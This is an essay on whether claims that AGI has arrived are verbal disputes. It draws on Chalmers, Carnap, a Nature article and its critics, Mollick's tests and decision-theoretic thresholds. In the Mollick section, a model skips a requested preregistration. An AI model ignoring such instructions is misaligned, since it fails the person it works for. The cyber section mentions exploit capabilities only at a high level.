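The American philosopher and psychologist William James described an argument about whether a man goes around a squirrel. The squirrel is on a tree trunk, and as the man walks around the tree to see it, the squirrel moves too, always facing him from the opposite side. The man goes around the squirrel if that means passing north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Everyone in the argument knew where the man and the squirrel had been, so they disagreed only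 about the phrase "go around".

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers developed a general test for such cases. The people in a dispute stop using the contested word and look for a remaining disagreement that was part of the original dispute. If they find none, they were probably arguing about what the word means. Chalmers allows for exceptions, because a few concepts may be too basic to express in other words. Intelligence doesn't seem to be one of them, since Legg and Hutter restated it in terms of rewards, and Chollet in terms of skill and experience.

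To apply the test to the claim that AGI has arrived, everyone has to stop saying "AGI", "intelligent" and "general". Agüera y Arcas, who thinks AGI arrived several years ago, would then say that language models can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of current AI, rejected Huang's announcement. According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), he accepts that Astra has made important advances in areas such as programming, but sees no evidence that it has the necessary abilities in every area. Both statements could be true, so the two men may disagree mainly about how much a system has to do to count as AGI.

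Other parts of the dispute concern facts. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, said he was confident that people could find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*. Anyone can test this by looking for such things. Whether Astra could learn a job over six months as well as a new employee is also a question of fact, since two people could agree on what every word means and still expect different answers.

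Disputes about a label can have consequences. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, for example, once depended on a declaration of AGI. According to StudioMeyer (2026), Brockman said at Astra's launch that the term was no longer a contractual trigger and had become "a mission concept or spiritual concept". If so, less depends on the label than before, and questions of fact deserve more attention.

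### Carnap's four criteria

People who discover that they are using a word differently may still want a better meaning for it. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one for use in science. He thought it made little sense to ask whether the replacement was correct, because the everyday concept is too vague to settle the matter. We can only ask whether it is satisfactory, and whether another would be more so. He proposed four criteria:

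- Similarity: people can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one. Considerable differences are allowed. Zoologists improved the concept of a fish by excluding whales and seals, which people had once counted as fish.
- Exactness: the new concept has clear rules of use that connect it with other scientific concepts.
- Fruitfulness: it helps researchers to state many general laws.
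- Simplicity: it is as simple as the other three criteria permit.

Joseph Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, applies these criteria to six definitions of intelligence: IQ scores, complex problem solving, collecting rewards, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently and predicting. He also gives examples of how a definition can fail. Defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would be exact and simple, but nothing like what people mean by the word. Defining it as making the best use of one's memory would not allow exact comparisons between people and machines, because an engineer can add memory to a machine but not to a person.

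Chen thinks prediction comes closest to a good definition of intelligence, because it explains a lot and researchers can test it. But it doesn't explain how predictions lead to useful behaviour. For example, someone who always foresees rain but never takes an umbrella still gets wet. Chen therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions.

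This addition brings the definition closer to ordinary use but makes it less exact, because an examiner has to decide what counts as a benefit, much like choosing the rewards in Legg and Hutter's formula. Wang had also used Carnap's criteria and chose to define intelligence as adaptation under limited knowledge and resources. The criteria can rule out bad definitions, but they don't specify how much similarity to give up for more exactness or fruitfulness, so careful people can use them and choose different definitions.

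Carnap's own work on probability suggests that choosing a single definition may not be necessary. He found that scholars used "probability" both for the degree to which evidence supports a claim, as when a detective says that a suspect is probably guilty, and for how often something happens in the long run, as when a casino owner talks about the odds at roulette. He concluded that no broader concept covered both, and gave them separate names. Chen wants "intelligent" to mean the same thing for people and machines because using one word for two concepts causes misunderstandings. Giving the concepts separate names, as Wang does with skill and intelligence, would also prevent those misunderstandings.

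Carnap also distinguished concepts that classify, such as "warm", from those that compare, such as "warmer", and those that measure, such as temperature. Answering "Is Astra AGI?" requires a cutoff, but answering "Can Astra do more kinds of office work than Sol?" doesn't. Two people can agree on how to rank systems by capability and still disagree about where AGI begins, just as they can agree on the temperature and disagree about whether the day is warm.

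### Measuring generality instead

Dhar and colleagues would replace intelligence with generality, meaning average performance across tasks. They identify three assumptions behind intelligence tests: that a system should handle many kinds of task, that a fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence, and that one underlying trait explains success. They think evaluators need only the first.

In the paper's example, three engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One trains a robot on all three sports, and it learns to play them all. Another prepares a robot only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The third tries to build in an "athletic intelligence" that would produce skill at every sport, but the paper claims no such trait could satisfy the three sports' conflicting demands.

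The example shows that an engineer can aim for breadth without believing in an underlying trait. It doesn't rule out such a trait, because the paper assumes that the sports' demands conflict. The successful engineer also knew all three sports in advance. If the robot then had to learn to swim, its average over the other three sports would not help much in predicting how well it would do, unless something carried over from them.

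Dhar and colleagues also prove that using n tasks instead of one reduces a bound on the error for unseen tasks by a factor of about √n, so 100 tasks would make the bound about ten times tighter. But this applies only if the unseen tasks come from the same distribution as the tested ones, which an evaluator worried about unfamiliar work can't assume.

Measured generality is therefore useful to buyers who know what they want a system to do. Someone interested in unfamiliar tasks also needs a concept of learning, and a developer looking for a system's weaknesses needs a profile of its abilities. These concepts can be used together without deciding which one is really intelligence, just as doctors measure blood pressure, eyesight and lung capacity without deciding which one is really health. The disadvantage of keeping several concepts is that people often don't state which one they mean.

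### The argument in Nature

In February 2026 four researchers at the University of California San Diego argued that general intelligence had already arrived. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, start from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Their lead author is the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen. Their argument, published in the journal Nature, has five main steps:

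1. Humans clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly lacks it, even though no exact line separates systems that have it from those that don't.
2. No individual human is perfect or can do every cognitive task, so general intelligence can't require either. Nor does it require a brain like ours or superhuman ability.
3. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do. No single test is decisive, but the evidence accumulates, and the same should apply to machines.
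4. Language models have enough breadth and depth by this standard.
5. So if individual humans have general intelligence, current language models have it too.

Erika Johnson, writing for the university, describes three levels of evidence for the fourth step. The lowest is ordinary conversation. In a Turing test run by other researchers at the university, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. The middle level includes achieving gold-medal results in academic olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few humans make. Chen and colleagues think the best models have reached the lower two.

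They also answer several objections. Models usually act only when asked, but so did the Oracle of Delphi, and a source of accurate answers would still be intelligent. Models have no bodies, but people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. Models invent facts, but people also have false memories. Models need far more data than children do, but a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took one.

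Philosophers criticised these answers in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Daniel Story objected that Chen and colleagues' article changes its standard. It starts by comparing machines with humans on human tasks, and some human cognitive tasks involve controlling a body, but it then treats requiring a body as a bias in favour of humans. The alien on the radio could be intelligent without meeting the opening definition. Story's objection seems right, but Chen and colleagues could answer it by limiting the definition to nonphysical tasks, as Morris and colleagues do.

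Will Conner thought the Oracle was too quick an answer. He argued that a generally intelligent system plausibly must carry knowledge between domains, form new goals in new situations and pursue them flexibly. Both sides accept that models rarely start work unprompted, so whether intelligence requires them to depends largely on what the word means. Examiners can, however, test how well models carry knowledge between domains, because that is a question of fact.

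The chess comparison also ignores that the masters, like the two Portuguese speakers, are equally skilled but probably not equally able to learn. Elisa Freschi made a related objection, that a child who learns a language from few examples seems to recognise patterns, whereas a model depends on sheer quantity of data. Chen and colleagues are right that slow learning doesn't reduce a skill once someone has it, but that answers the objection only if intelligence is defined as performance.

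Tim Maudlin's objection to the third step is the most serious. He starts with the giant table of stored answers, which could pass any test taken through a keyboard without being intelligent. He then argues that what we can infer from behaviour depends on what else we know. A glance is enough to tell that an apple in a grocery store grew on a tree, but it wouldn't be if we knew that many people were making convincing fake fruit. For the same reason, asking for more evidence from a machine than from a person is reasonable rather than biased. *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026), a letter in Nature, expresses a similar doubt in its title.

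Maudlin's argument supports Mitchell's caution about machines' exam results, but it doesn't show that language models lack general intelligence. An examiner can respond with more varied and less familiar tests, though these probably wouldn't satisfy Maudlin, who says that good output alone could never persuade him. He might then agree with Chen and colleagues about everything a model can do and disagree only about whether calling it intelligent also depends on how it does those things.

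### Jagged AGI

Before testing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, defined AGI in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. He noted that this definition excludes most jobs, because using a computer is only one part of them. After trying the model, he called it "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", because its abilities still fell well below human level in important parts of many tasks.

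In one test, Mollick asked Fable to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It read public agendas from 201 governments to write the first issues. Mollick said the same plan from a team of his MBA students would have impressed him. He stopped before the launch because he worried that customers would get too little for their money, so the test didn't show whether Fable could run the business.

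Fable also wrote an economics paper on how fees affect the number of new companies. Mollick thought it was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students, but not publishable. It was 182 pages long because Fable answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. Fable also didn't preregister the study, though he had asked it to. When he asked for a website about a famously hard literature course, the first version was accurate but boring. Fable could fix such problems in minutes, but only after he pointed them out.

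Under Mollick's definition, needing a supervisor to catch these problems might not count against Fable, because the final work may be just as good. The need for a supervisor does count against Fable under the Charter's definition, which requires a highly autonomous system. The same experiments therefore support calling Fable AGI more strongly under Mollick's definition than under the Charter's, even though nobody disputes the results.

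### Astra and the older tests

The AGI Society took a broader approach and compared Astra with many tests that researchers had proposed. Some are practical, such as the coffee test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar house. In the robot student test, a machine has to attend university and earn a degree. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain by how they built it. The AGI Society found that none of the tests is generally accepted.

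For Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the comparison lists evidence only from earlier GPT models, not from Astra. Astra's published results cover reasoning, software, science, cybersecurity and professional work, but no task like making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* (2026) reports that the AGI Society separated direct results from estimates, results of earlier systems, and abilities for which it found no comparable test. It concluded that the published evidence did not yet establish that Astra was AGI. A missing result leaves the claim that AGI has arrived without support in that area, but it doesn't show that Astra would fail.

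Evaluators can also credit a result to the wrong system. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI said an internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and Astra had helped formalise and check it. AGI Society therefore treats the proof as evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do, rather than as Astra's achievement.

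The comparison also includes ten tasks from a bet that Marcus made in 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, about what AI could do by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning almost any new video game, writing a Pulitzer-quality book, and making a Nobel-quality scientific discovery. Marcus and Brundage agreed that completing eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus estimated that Astra might manage one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026).

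Almost no human could do eight of these tasks either. Passing would be strong evidence of general ability, but failing is weak evidence that a system lacks an ordinary person's general ability. Marcus's low estimate is a good reply to someone who thinks Astra can do everything, but not to Chen and colleagues, who explicitly don't require the achievements of a Nobel laureate.

### How one result bears on different decisions

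An evaluator who knows what decision a test is for often doesn't need the word "AGI". The table gives a judgement of how much three of Astra's results should matter to three decisions.

| Astra's result | Whether to replace an office worker | Whether it has a dangerous cyber capability | Whether a theory of learning is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, with the adapter | A little | Hardly at all | A lot, if its training contained no similar games |
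| 41.4% on AutomationBench | A lot, for similar work | A little | A little, because training on similar tasks could explain it |
| 100% on ExploitBench | Hardly at all | A lot | A little, for the same reason |

The evaluator also has to decide how sure to be before acting. Let p be the probability, after testing, that a system has the ability in question. Acting as if it does is worthwhile when:

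p > C / (B + C)

Here B is the benefit of acting if the system has the ability, and C is the loss from acting if it doesn't. When acting by mistake would cause a large loss, the evaluator needs to be nearly certain that the system has the ability. When missing the ability would be much worse than acting by mistake, a small probability is enough.

### Whether it can replace a worker

An employer needs a performance definition limited to one job. For example, an insurance company that wants to replace a claims handler needs a system that can work without someone checking every step, even if it can't write poetry. The Charter's definition requires this autonomy, and Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* argues that Astra has moved further towards it than any earlier OpenAI model. On OSWorld 2.0, Astra scored higher than Sol and took about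 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol.

Results on the company's own claims would be better evidence. The company could test the system on a random sample of last year's claims, using the software it plans to use at work, and ask experienced staff to grade the results without knowing who produced them. A trial of several months would show whether the system remembers corrections and how it handles unusual claims. Benchmarks can help the company decide which systems to try, but Astra's 9.6% on the long tasks in GDPx is a good reason to run the trial too.

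Suppose replacing the handler would save $50,000 if the system could do the job and cost $200,000 in wrong payments and new hiring if it couldn't. The company should then be more than 80% sure that the system can do the job before replacing anyone. If it keeps the handler on during a trial to catch mistakes, a failure might cost only $20,000. If the benefit stayed the same, the trial would be worthwhile as long as the system had more than about a 29% chance of being able to do the job. In practice, the company would save less while paying for both the handler and the system, so the threshold would be somewhat higher.

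Wrongly replacing a worker with an AI system is usually a more expensive mistake than wrongly keeping the worker, especially if experienced people leave and don't come back. A company that can't find enough staff may lose more by wrongly rejecting the system. These costs depend on the job, so an employer can't use a general announcement that AGI has arrived to decide how sure it needs to be that the system can do the work.

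### Whether it has a dangerous capability

A safety evaluator needs a definition of the specific capability being evaluated, and general intelligence may be irrelevant to that capability. OpenAI's internal rules set a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to Business Standard, a system reaches this threshold if it can find unknown weaknesses and build working attacks on well-defended systems largely by itself. A program that could do nothing else would still qualify.

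Astra was OpenAI's first model to cross the threshold. It got a perfect score on ExploitBench, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of Google's browser that runs programs on web pages. These results would be just as worrying if Astra had scored low on memory or social skills.

Reliability also matters much less than it does for a worker. A system that succeeds in only 2% of attempts would be useless as an employee, but an attacker who could use it for 100 independent attempts would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98^100). Evaluators should therefore check whether any attempt succeeds. They should also test the system without its safety filters and with the best harness they can build, because a refusal or a poor harness can hide what it can do. Astra's better score on ARC-AGI-3 would be the relevant one here if the games measured something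 dangerous.

Missing a dangerous capability is normally a worse mistake than restricting a safe system. If releasing a dangerous system would do 50 times as much harm as restricting a safe one, restriction is worthwhile once the probability of danger exceeds about 2%. But unnecessary restrictions also do harm, because defenders lose a useful tool. OpenAI tried to reduce this harm by limiting full access to a small group of approved users. According to Diario TI, the public version would refuse to write certain attack programs but would still review code and fix flaws.

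### Whether a theory of learning is right

Researchers testing a theory of learning need controlled comparisons and a definition based on learning. Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, said in Scientific American's *Tests that AIs Often Fail and Humans Ace* that ARC-AGI-1 measures the ability to learn within a narrow domain.

Suppose a theory predicts that a model with fixed weights can't learn the rules of an unfamiliar game from a few moves. Astra's result with the adapter seems to refute it, but the theory's supporters could reply that Astra had been trained on thousands of similar games. To answer them, researchers would need to know what was in the training data, or to train two models that differed only in whether their training included such games. A company choosing an assistant would have little reason to pay for this experiment.

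Evidence can be very good here even if it is useless to an employer. Nobody would pay for the image sorting in Dohare and colleagues' experiments on loss of plasticity, but the results are informative because the researchers controlled what the networks had seen. Researchers would learn less from a much more capable commercial model if its developer kept the training secret.

The two possible errors are closer in harm here than in the other decisions. Accepting a wrong theory may waste years of research, and rejecting a right one may delay a useful method for just as long. Researchers can also publish the result with its uncertainty and wait for others to repeat the experiment before deciding. An employer with a vacancy or a developer with a launch date may be unable to wait.

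### Choosing a definition to get the answer you want

If the right definition depends on the purpose, people can choose the purpose that gives the answer they prefer. The consultancy Forrester accused Marcus of something like this in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Marcus had helped develop the ten-domain definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, but he judged Astra by the ten tasks in his bet, several of which seemed to Forrester closer to superintelligence. The complaint has some merit, though Marcus and Brundage had agreed on their list long before Astra existed.

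Forrester's own definition led it to the opposite conclusion. Its analysts classified Astra as an early form of competent AGI because of its learning, collaboration and ability to build tools. They acknowledged that its learning lasted only for a session and that its collaboration was unreliable, according to Diario TI. Someone who uses Patel's on-the-job sense of learning would not count what Astra does within a session as learning.

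Choosing a definition after seeing the results can make almost any conclusion likely. Suppose a system that isn't general has an independent 20% chance of meeting each of five definitions. It has a 67% chance of meeting at least one, and its maker can announce that one. A sceptic can likewise pick a test that a very capable system fails. If the system has an independent 90% chance of passing each of ten tests, it has a 65% chance of failing at least one.

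The remedy is to publish the purpose, definition, tasks, harness and pass mark before anyone sees the results. The tasks can stay secret if an independent group holds a copy. If the pass mark later proves too low, the evaluators can raise it for the next system, but they should still report that the current system passed. Some criteria need more detail first. For example, Chollet's criterion is that nobody can create tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, so anyone using it would have to state how many people will try to create such tasks, and for how long.

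A definition fixed in advance can still be a poor one. A company could choose an easy test, publish it and then pass it honestly, so it also matters who chooses. An employer who sets the pass mark too low for a new system will have to deal with its mistakes, while the company that sells the system may not. The people who would be harmed by a wrong conclusion about the system, or someone independent acting for them, have the best reason to choose carefully.
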